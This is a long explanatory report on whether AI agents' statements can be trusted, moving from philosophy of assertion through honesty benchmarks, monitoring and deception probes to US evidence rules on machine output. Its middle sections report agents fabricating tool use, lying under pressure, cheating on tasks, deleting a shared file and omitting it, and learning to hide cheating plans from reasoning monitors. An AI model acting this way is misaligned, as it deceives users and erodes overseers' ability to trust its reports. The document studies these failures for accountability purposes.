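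For a person to gain knowledge in this way, the claim must also be true. A defibrillator that plays "Attach the sticky pads to the patient's skin" does not give AI-testimony, because a person wrote that sentence in advance. "Yours is the cheapest" qualifies if the supplier reads it on a screen. But if the supplier's ordering software processes the message and ships the flour, no person has experienced the message, and the third condition fails. Both categories were made for people who talk to machines, and they fit trade between two programs poorly.

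Neither category identifies who is responsible for a false claim. Freiman traces responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system but acknowledges the problem of "many hands". The model's developer, the agent's operator and the bakery owner each contributed to the sentence about flour, but none of them wrote it. Freiman leaves the question of how to divide responsibility to later work.

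### Conversation as make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but that people treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe. The main theories of meaning require speakers to be connected in the right way to the things they talk about, to intend to communicate, or to follow conventions they could have broken. Mallory thinks chatbots meet none of these requirements.

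Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA, concluded that his secretary was deluded when she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Mallory doubts this, because if the secretary had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. She was more like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death.

Make-believe can teach people about the world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of Italy's boot imagines a boot and learns where to find a real town. Mallory says that people in the same way treat the marks on a calculator's screen as answers, and learn from them because the marks reliably match the mathematics. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, the only real difference between a calculator and a modern chatbot is how convincing the make-believe is.

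The flour order raises a further difficulty, because a game can transmit information but can't create a debt. An actor who promises 420 euros on stage owes nothing after the play. If the agent's promise to pay were only make-believe, the supplier would have shipped real flour for a fictional debt, unless somebody outside the game had agreed to pay. Mallory's account therefore explains how the supplier could learn from the agent better than how the supplier could do business with the agent.

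Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also hold that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. This need not matter for much of an order. If the supplier publishes a form with boxes for quantity, price and delivery date, the people who wrote the form have decided what "12" in the first box counts as, just as the coffee button on a vending machine means coffee whoever or whatever presses it. The difficulty is with sentences that the agent composes freely, such as its reason for choosing this supplier.

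### Whose assertion an agent makes

Perhaps the agent needs no beliefs or intentions because it speaks for someone who has them. In an example from Nickel, retold by Williams and Bayne, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She speaks, but the father is making the request and is responsible for it. When a child passes on a statement instead of a request, philosophers call it proxy assertion.

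Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two sorts of proxy. One reads out a script, and the words are the principal's assertion. The other is free to decide what to say, like a spokesperson who answers questions at a press conference. The spokesperson makes their own assertions about what the principal thinks, and people can hold them to account for errors. An agent that writes its own sentences resembles the spokesperson. But a spokesperson needs beliefs, understanding and something to lose, and proxy assertion was supposed to make these unnecessary.

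For the bakery, the answer differs from sentence to sentence. If the owner wrote "We pay within 30 days" and told the agent to include it, the owner asserts it and should know whether it is true. The owner had no part in "I compared three suppliers", and the word "I" doesn't refer to the owner. The supplier could treat that sentence as the owner's assertion only by assuming that the owner endorsed it in advance.

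Mitchell Green and Jan Michel defend such advance endorsement with the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department endorses each fine although no officer wrote it. There are three possible answers to the question of what a principal must know to do this honestly.

The strictest requirement is that the principal must know each claim to be true. This rules out nearly everything an agent composes, because the principal has never considered, for example, whether a particular supplier is the cheapest. A weaker requirement is that the principal must know the agent to be reliable on claims of this kind, for instance after checking a sample. Under the weakest requirement, the principal need only have accepted the risk.

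The second answer is the most natural, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose the owner knows that 98% of the agent's price claims are true, and the agent makes 200 of them in a year. The owner can reasonably believe each one, but if errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are true is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. An owner who says "Everything my agent tells you about prices is true" is therefore asserting something they ought to disbelieve.

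The owner can honestly offer a guarantee: "If my agent tells you something false about prices, I will cover your loss." This would cost about 120 euros a year if the agent is expected to make four false claims, with an average loss of 30 euros each. The guarantee has its own sincerity condition, which is that the owner must intend to pay. But that intention concerns the owner's own conduct, so the owner can have it without reading any of the agent's messages.

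In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that proxy accounts fail for assistants that keep learning after they are sold. A speaker owes the truth to the particular person they address. If an imagined future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa orders chocolate but socks arrive, Amazon owes the customer an apology. If Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be odd to blame Amazon, because Amazon couldn't control what Alexa said and had told the customer that the device was still learning. Nobody else seems responsible either. Löhr concludes that people must either extend the concept of responsibility to chatbots or accept that chatbots don't really speak, and prefers the first.

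The argument is strongest when the person who hears the false statement also chose the device and accepted its limits. The flour supplier neither chose the agent nor agreed to put up with one that was still learning, whereas the owner chose to let the agent write to suppliers and could have restricted it to a form. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports a similar ruling in Germany, where the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for its website chatbot's misleading claims to consumers and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party.

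### Someone who stands behind the words, or someone to blame

Being liable for a statement is different from vouching for it. Sparrow and Flenady warn that, once machines' outputs are in use, people may be held responsible for claims they never made and could not have checked. In their account, a person can turn a machine's output into something others may rely on by vouching for it. That person must be willing to answer for the output and able to judge whether the machine works properly.

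A proof of personhood shows that a unique person is connected with an account, but not what that person knows or has agreed to. It does connect the agent to someone with something to lose, which the agent otherwise lacks. If the agent lies, the supplier can bar the account, and the person cannot come back with the same credential. This gives the person a reason to restrain the agent, although they may never learn what it said, and the supplier can't ask them.

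A signed grant usually names an owner, or can be traced to one, and shows that the owner accepted certain orders. It does not necessarily cover what the agent says to obtain them. Suppose the agent invents an offer of 405 euros, which persuades the supplier to lower its price to 400. The order is within the owner's limit and every signature is valid. The owner has gained 20 euros from a lie they neither told nor knew about. The supplier has someone to blame, and perhaps someone who will pay, but nobody vouched for the agent's claim about the other offer.

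| What the supplier has | Who loses if the words are false? | Has anyone vouched for the words? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood | An anonymous person, if the supplier bars the account | No |
| Grant to place orders | The owner, if the supplier can hold them liable | No, only for orders within the limit |
| Grant with a promise to answer for certain kinds of statement | The owner, up to the amount promised | Yes, if the owner has grounds to trust such statements |
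| Owner's approval of the exact message | The owner | Yes, if the owner read it and had grounds to believe it |

The third arrangement would need only one more sentence in the grant, such as "I answer for my agent's statements about competing offers, up to 100 euros per order." Software could check that the owner signed that sentence, but not whether the owner had any grounds for it.

The supplier could find out by telephoning the owner. The reply "The agent said so" is at best an excuse. Sparrow and Flenady, following the philosopher John McDowell, distinguish an exculpation of this kind, which tries to free the speaker from blame, from a justification, which gives a reason to believe the claim. An owner who replies "I checked its last fifty price comparisons against the mills' own pages, and one was wrong" has given a justification, and need not understand how the model works to do so.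 Sparrow and Flenady accept that having watched a machine perform reliably over time may be enough, provided that the observer is someone whose judgement their peers have reason to trust.

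## How often agents' reports match what they did

If an owner checks fifty of an agent's price comparisons and finds one wrong, the owner learns roughly how often the agent errs. That error rate doesn't show whether the agent misread a page or reported a comparison that, according to its own notes, it never finished. The distinction matters because a better model might misread fewer pages and still report unfinished comparisons as complete.

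### Mistakes, contradictions and omissions

Suppose the bakery's agent writes to the owner, "I compared three suppliers and ordered from the first." The report could fail in three ways.

- **A mistake** is a false report that agrees with everything else the model represents as true. Two of the three websites belong to the same mill under different names. The agent counted three suppliers and would give that number to anyone who asked.
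- **A contradiction** is a report that conflicts with what the model otherwise represents as true. The third page failed to load and the agent's notes record the failure, but the message still says three.
- **An omission** leaves out something the reader needed. The agent did compare three suppliers and did order from the first, but the second was cheaper.

A log or a supplier's receipt can show that a report is false, but not always whether the agent was mistaken or contradicted what it took to be true. A checker needs separate evidence of this, such as the model's answer to a neutral question when nothing depends on the answer, its written reasoning, or a measurement of its internal activity. Identifying an omission requires the full record and a judgement about what the reader needed, which no log contains. The owner can still ask the agent directly whether any supplier charged less. If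 it answers correctly, it had the information and left it out.

### Honesty measured apart from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) say in *The MASK Benchmark* that many benchmarks presented as tests of honesty actually measure accuracy. They first ask each model about a fact in neutral terms, in several wordings, to find out what it treats as true. In a separate conversation, they give it a reason to say something else. They count a lie if the statement made under pressure contradicts the neutral answers. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so under pressure, counts as inaccurate but honest.

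The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples that people wrote or selected by hand. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, lists six kinds of pressure:

- a situation that makes it convenient to deny a well-known fact
- private facts in the model's instructions, with encouragement to tell the user a different story
- a falsehood the model has already told, which it can defend or drop
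- a request for invented or altered statistics
- a half-written draft containing falsehoods, to be continued
- a request for disinformation

The private facts come closest to the bakery's situation. An owner could write in the agent's instructions that the bakery can't pay until September and that suppliers need reassurance. The true facts are then in the prompt, so there is no need to ask what the model believes.

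Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Under pressure, the models lied in roughly 20% to 60% of their answers, depending on the model. These models are old, and the researchers designed the prompts to provoke lying, so the rates don't predict how often an agent lies in ordinary trade. In many examples the pressure also comes from the model's own instructions, so the benchmark partly measures whether a model will lie for a dishonest principal. That matters to the flour supplier because it didn't write the agent's instructions and can't read them.

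### Actions that never took place

Agents can also invent work without any pressure to deceive. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, published in 2025 by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 had no tool for running code. Across hundreds of conversations, some with people and some with an AI model posing as a user, o3 often claimed to have run code anyway. In one case it gave a user a large number and said it had tested that the number was prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't, o3 blamed a copying error. In other conversations it claimed to have used a laptop.

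Transluce suggested a cause for some of these reports that may not involve lying and doesn't fit the definition of a contradiction well. The software discarded o3's private reasoning after each turn, so when a user asked how it had got an answer, the model no longer had a record of what it had done. It could only answer that it had no record or produce a plausible story, and training that rewarded correct final answers gave it little incentive to do the former. Part of the remedy is to let an agent read its own log before it reports.

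An agent that does keep such records could still overstate what it achieved. Suppose a company asks an agent to find a better way to train a model, and the agent's write-up presents a tiny gain as a breakthrough. A reader who knows the measured gain can correct the write-up. Much research can't be measured so simply, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that existing tests of AI researchers cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

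The closest evidence on whether logs expose agents' false reports is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. In 25 of the incidents, an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from their transcripts or other logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is encouraging, but the collection could not include deceptions that nobody noticed. It also doesn't show how often such incidents occur, because METR gathered incidents rather than sampling ordinary work.

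### Why cheating is not the same as a false report

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker lists the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

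| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The large differences are more reliable than the small ones. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide to rank it confidently against models with similar scores. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

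In Gray Swan's test, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. It can do any of these and still report truthfully what it did. Suppose the owner's software lets the bakery's agent order only when three quotes are on file. If the agent writes two of the quotes itself, it has cheated, but if it then reports "Two websites were down, so I made up their quotes", the report is true. Another agent might collect all three quotes properly and misstate the lowest price in its report. Gray Swan's test would count only the first agent, and a test of whether reports are true would count only the second.

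Cheating gives an agent something to leave out of its report. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It cheated by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and it omitted the deletion by finishing without filing a report.

Other tests use different criteria. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any action outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules. NIST has looked for what it calls solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real situation the test imitates. An agent that did this and wrote "I fixed the fault" would be telling the truth but omitting where the fix came from. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The lowest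 rate of shortcut-taking was 0%, for one of Anthropic's models. Skipped checks matter for reports because the agent often goes on to say that everything has passed.

All these counts depend on detecting the cheating. AISI used an AI monitor to read each agent's full reasoning and actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST had people confirm every successful cheat it reported, which removes false alarms but doesn't find cheats that its search tool missed.

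### Training a model to confess

If agents leave things out of their reports, one response is to ask for a second report just to list faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for this, which the company calls an early proof of concept. After its normal answer, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it followed them, and any shortcuts it took. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer, so training gives the model no incentive to hide what it did to get a good score.

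OpenAI tried this on a version of GPT-5. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the results of five tests for hallucination, in which a model states something it has made up:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These outcomes cover 95.3% of cases. Within them, the model hallucinated 44% of the time and confessed to 93% of its hallucinations. About 22% of its confessions were to hallucinations that hadn't occurred. The absence of a confession was more informative, since the model had hallucinated in only about 6% of the cases where it confessed nothing.

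For the bakery, a confession could reveal the price that the agent left out of its report. It would not help with the two mills that turned out to be one, because models don't confess to faults they don't recognise. So the method works much better for contradictions and omissions than for mistakes. A confession is also one more statement by the same model, and OpenAI measured confessions in tests where the researchers could establish what had happened. An owner would have to check a sample of confessions against the logs before relying on the rest. The supplier receives only what the owner's software forwards, and an owner whose agent has confessed to inventing a rival offer may not want to forward the confession.

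### Written reasoning as evidence of sincerity

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the bakery agent's reasoning contains "the third page didn't load, but I'll say I compared three", the false report contradicts that reasoning, and the owner hardly needs further evidence.

When AISI tested frontier models on cybersecurity exercises in 2026, all of them tried to cheat without being prompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in its reasoning and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. In both cases, the reasoning shows that the model had not simply missed the rule.

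Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence than reasoning that admits wrongdoing. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are long out of date, but a newer model's written reasoning is also text the model produces on the way to an answer, and it need not include everything that influenced the answer.

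Penalising a model's reasoning in training can also make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to read another's reasoning and flag plans to cheat. This worked well, but when they also penalised the second model in training for flagged reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing the plan down. A supplier who wanted to rely on a model's reasoning would therefore need to know how the developer had trained it, which only the developer can say. AISI has separately warned that monitoring may become harder as models improve.

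### Readings of internal activity

A probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, instead of in the model's words. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using examples in which they had instructed the model to be honest or dishonest about simple facts. They then tested the probe in different situations, such as one in which the model concealed insider trading. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers.

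Despite these impressive figures, most of the probe's alarms could be wrong in ordinary work, where deception may be rare. Suppose one report in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 97% of deceptive reports but also flags 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 reports, it would flag 97 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be right. The probe would be useful for choosing which reports a person should read, but a poor basis for refusing an order.

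The researchers knew which of the probe's training examples were dishonest because they had asked the model to be dishonest. A model that misleads a supplier because doing so worked in its own training may not show the same pattern. A probe trained on instructed lies might also miss omissions, since an agent can leave out a price while every sentence it writes is true. Only the developer can apply the method to a closed model, because it requires access to the model's internal activations.

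Ren and colleagues found that changing this activity made models more honest on MASK, which supports the idea that something inside a model corresponds to honesty. An agent's owner could use such a method to prevent some lies but still couldn't prove to anyone else that a particular message was sincere.

### A track record with stated limits

A relying party could look at how often an agent has failed at a particular kind of work, without judging whether the agent is sincere. That failure rate is useful only alongside the conditions under which it was measured. A model that rarely errs when comparing prices may do badly at negotiating credit, and the same model behaves differently with other tools and instructions.

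Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September, propose a standard form for such a record. Several of them work with MLCommons, a non-profit organisation known for AI benchmarks. Each profile makes one claim that tests can refute: a particular deployed agent works reliably within a stated boundary. They write the boundary as

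S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where D is the deployment. T is how much the agent does without a person, on a scale from 0 to 4. O is the setting, including the task, the data, the customers and the country. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it, such as spending caps and logs. The profile covers the model together with its software, tools, permissions and owner, so a good result for the model alone can't replace it.

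One example is a bank's agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime. It may read case files, draft an account of the case and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case or contact a customer. The profile includes minimum conditions, called floors, and the bank can't issue the profile if the agent fails any of them, whatever its average score. One floor is "No fabricated facts in a drafted narrative", which applies to the agent's reports but doesn't distinguish a mistake from a lie.

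Who stands behind the profile depends on its level.

| Level | What happens | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | The institution compiles its documents and settings, and runs no tests | The institution |
| 2, validated | The institution tests the agent in its own environment | The institution |
| 3, verified | A qualified outsider runs the same tests there | An independent assessor |

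Parts of the claim can have different levels, for example if an outsider has tested the controls but not the setting. The headline level is then the lowest one. An assessor can also run the agent in a shared test environment with hidden scenarios. This allows comparisons between institutions but adds no assurance about how the agent behaves in its real job.

A profile is valid for a limited time, which for the alert-reviewing agent is one month or until a material change to the model, the tools, the range of cases or the controls. In another example, a vendor releases a new version of a payment agent's model. The profile lists this as an event that voids it, so the bank suspends the profile until it has tested the agent again. This is sensible because a track record applies only to the configuration that produced it, but it works only if someone notices the change. If a company serves its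 model over the internet and alters it without notice, the bank may keep relying on the old model's profile.

No institution uses these profiles yet. Hsu and colleagues still have to decide who qualifies as an independent assessor, how to keep tests trustworthy when agents can recognise them, and how many times to repeat a test, which determines how much confidence a clean result justifies.

### What 300 clean trials can rule out

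Suppose an assessor gives the bakery's agent 300 purchasing tasks, compares every report with the logs, and finds no false reports. Let p be the true chance that a report is false. If the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean reports in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

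So the test rules out failure rates above about 1%, in the sense that an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It does not rule out a rate of 0.5%. A bakery whose agent sends suppliers 200 price claims a year could still have one or two false ones, which it can tolerate. A bank whose agents write 100,000 reports a month could have up to 1,000 false ones a month.

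If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. An assessor needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to rule out rates above one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out rates above one in 10,000. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. If the profile expires every month, the assessor has to repeat the trials every month.

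The calculation also assumes that the assessor catches every false report, and the readers in *Hearsay* fell well short of that. An assessor who catches only half the false reports and finds none in 300 can conclude only that the true rate of false reports is below about 2%.

Repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. If the assessor runs 30 different tasks ten times each, the agent may fail a given task every time or never. In that extreme case, the test amounts to 30 trials, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

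The trials must also resemble the agent's real work, including the presence of any other agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on problems that an automated check would accept or reject, and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

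Rejecting the cheat helped only somewhat, as 34% of agents still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer turn it down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid measured cheating, not false reports, but testing agents one at a time would miss the influence of neighbours in either case. Hsu and colleagues partly account for this by recording how agents are connected and voiding the profile when new paths of delegation appear. A clean record over 300 orders handled alone would be weak evidence of how the bakery's agent would behave once it began sharing notes with other bakeries' agents.

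## How courts treat claims made by machines

A clean record over 300 orders may be enough to persuade a supplier to ship flour, but a court has to decide whether a specific statement may count against a specific person. Suppose the hosting company's log contains this entry by the bakery's agent: "The owner told me to mention a rival offer of 405 euros." No such offer existed. A prosecutor charges the owner with fraud, the owner denies giving the instruction, and nobody else saw the exchange.

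### What a human witness gives a court

If a clerk had overheard the instruction, the court would have four safeguards. The clerk would have to swear or affirm to tell the truth, in a form that the US Federal Rules of Evidence require to be "designed to impress that duty on the witness's conscience". The clerk would need personal knowledge and could not simply repeat a rumour. The owner's lawyer could cross-examine the clerk about how loud the ovens were, or whether the owner had just refused the clerk a raise. And a clerk who knowingly lied about something important would risk up to five years in prison for perjury under US federal law.

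| Safeguard | What a machine can supply |
|---|---|
| Oath | The words, but no conscience for them to impress |
| Personal knowledge | A record made at the time, if other evidence shows that the machine received the event it describes |
| Cross-examination | Access to its code, data and logs, and repeated tests |
| Penalty for perjury | Nothing, unless a person answers for the output |

The last row is close to the reason Sparrow and Flenady give for denying that machines can testify. The third row is more promising because an expert with access to the agent could give it the same conversation 1,000 times and count how often it records an instruction that nobody gave. A lawyer can't repeat the clerk's morning to run a similar test. Questioning the agent in court would be a poor substitute, since its answers would be new outputs, possibly from an updated model with no record of that day. OpenAI's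 o3 invented explanations in much the same situation.

### Why the hearsay rule fits machines badly

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't question the person who made it. For example, the clerk could not testify, "A colleague told me the owner ordered it," unless one of many exceptions applied.

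The American hearsay rules define a statement as something a person asserts, which excludes claims made by machines. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man arrested near the Mexican border said he had still been in Mexico. Prosecutors showed a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates of the arrest. The appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay if the program had placed and labelled it, although the same label typed by a person would have been hearsay.

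The law professor Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that this distinction doesn't fit the purpose of the hearsay rule. Lawyers distrust second-hand statements because the speaker may have lied, expressed the point badly, forgotten or misperceived. Roth found a counterpart to each problem in machines. A designer can build a machine to give false results, its output can be ambiguous, its condition can deteriorate, and it can work from bad data or mistaken assumptions. She proposed giving the opposing party ways to test machine evidence, such as access to the software before trial and a record of its earlier outputs. In some cases, the people who designed or operated the machine would also have to testify.

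The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, also doubts that hearsay law can help. In its report of 17 May 2026, it reasons that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and an AI process cannot be cross-examined. It prefers to treat AI output like an expert's opinion and ask whether the method behind it is reliable.

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School disagrees. He points out in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If the officer had asked another person, the answer would be hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit.

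Some hearsay exceptions would transfer better than others. Courts admit an "excited utterance" on the theory that a startled person has no time to make up a lie, which is a poor fit for a model that can make up a statement almost instantly. A judge could apply the exception for statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness to an agent's log by asking who else kept a copy and whether the supplier's receipts agree. Bellin's proposal also has the advantage of covering ordinary factual reports, such as "the owner told me to", as well as the conclusions an expert might draw.

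### Three routes into an American courtroom

For now, a party in a federal court can introduce a machine's output in three main ways. A facial recognition match between a suspect and a security video illustrates how they differ.

An expert can testify about the software's match. Under Rule 702, whoever calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The other side can then ask the expert how often the software picks the wrong person.

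A lay operator can testify instead, such as the committee's example of someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The operator can truthfully say which photograph they uploaded and which name the software returned, and that they don't know its error rate.

Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a written certificate replace the live witness. In it, a qualified person certifies that a record came from an electronic process that produces an accurate result. The other side must receive notice in time to challenge it. The certificate deals with authenticity, which has a low standard of proof. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is.

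An engineer at the hosting company could honestly sign such a certificate for the bakery's log. It would support the claim that the company's logging system recorded the entry on 3 June, but not the claim that the owner gave the instruction. The committee notes that the other side can still object that the certified information is unreliable. It is concerned that neither an operator nor a certificate clearly triggers Rule 702, so a party with weak software could avoid the reliability test by not calling an expert.

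### When the person who signed has to appear

Criminal defendants in the United States also have a Sixth Amendment right to confront the witnesses against them. Three Supreme Court decisions about forensic tests show when a signature makes someone a witness.

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors used sworn certificates from laboratory analysts, who did not appear at trial, to prove that a substance was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the analysts were witnesses and that the defendant had a right to question them. By contrast, the Court said that a clerk may certify in writing that a copy of an official record is accurate, but may not write a new statement for the trial about what the record shows. A Rule 902(13) certificate in a criminal case is therefore safest when it states only where the record came from.

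*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) involved a machine that measured the alcohol in a driver's blood. The analyst who had signed the report was on unpaid leave, so the prosecution called a colleague who knew the laboratory's procedures but had not seen this test. New Mexico's highest court accepted the colleague's testimony because the signer had merely copied a number from the machine. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the signer had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that he had followed the procedure and that nothing had affected the result. The colleague could not vouch for any of this or explain why the signer was on leave.

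In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a substitute analyst gave his own opinion but relied on an absent analyst's notes. The Court held that if an expert repeats such notes to support an opinion, and they support it only if they are true, the jury is being asked to accept them as true. Prosecutors therefore can't avoid the defendant's right to confront witnesses by calling the notes background. The Court left Arizona's courts to decide whether these notes were the kind of statement the right covers. According to the committee, lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on an absent analyst's report without disclosing it, but most have decided that *Smith* forbids this.

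These decisions require the signer to appear when the signer vouches for something only they did or saw. They don't settle what happens when no person vouches for anything. Justice Sotomayor stressed in *Bullcoming* that the case did not concern a printout introduced alone, and several lower courts have held that raw machine output has no human witness to confront.

Suppose a laboratory has an AI agent do an analyst's whole job. The agent checks the seal on a video feed, runs the machine and writes "I followed the procedure". Statements like these made the analyst in *Bullcoming* a witness, but here no person has made them. If courts apply the printout cases to the agent's report, the defendant will lose the right to question an analyst because the laboratory automated the analyst's work.

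### From the first draft of Rule 707 to the second

The committee tried to close the gap in Rule 702 with a new Rule 707. In May 2025 it voted eight to one to recommend publishing a draft for comment, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, and the draft came out in August. As Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains, the draft rule applied to machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert witness. Such evidence had to meet Rule 702's four requirements if a person's testimony to the same conclusion would have been subject to that rule.

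The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, observed that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. Some commenters wanted an expert in every case, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. The committee also received testimony calling for standards written for machines, so that judges would not have to translate a vocabulary designed for human experts (*Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet*, 2026).

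On 7 May 2026 the committee settled on a new version with four main changes:

- It covers "artificial intelligence", meaning a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set.
- The party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it.
- In exceptional circumstances, the judge may accept other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.
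- The other side must receive reasonable notice.

The draft's commentary suggests that a judge examine, among other things, whether the training data suit the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been shown, but an expert can overcome this by explaining how developers trained the system and presenting studies of its errors. For this purpose, an agent's owner could use the kind of reliability profile that Hsu and colleagues propose, if it covers the same deployment and sort of task.

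The committee did not publish this version for comment. It decided to first consult technology experts at its autumn meeting about the wording and whether the rule was needed.

### The arguments over Rule 707

Two supporters, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee itself argues that a party should not be able to avoid the standards for an expert's opinion by having a machine give it.

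Opponents reply that no problem has yet appeared and that courts should wait to see how AI develops. Their argument would be more persuasive if defendants could easily recognise unreliable software, but a defendant who never learns how a program reached its result has little basis for objecting to it.

The Washington Legal Foundation warns in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence, the opposite of its purpose. Others worried that it would invite parties to do without experts. Roth replied in a comment letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that "the status quo already allows this". The redraft mostly addresses this objection by normally requiring an expert.

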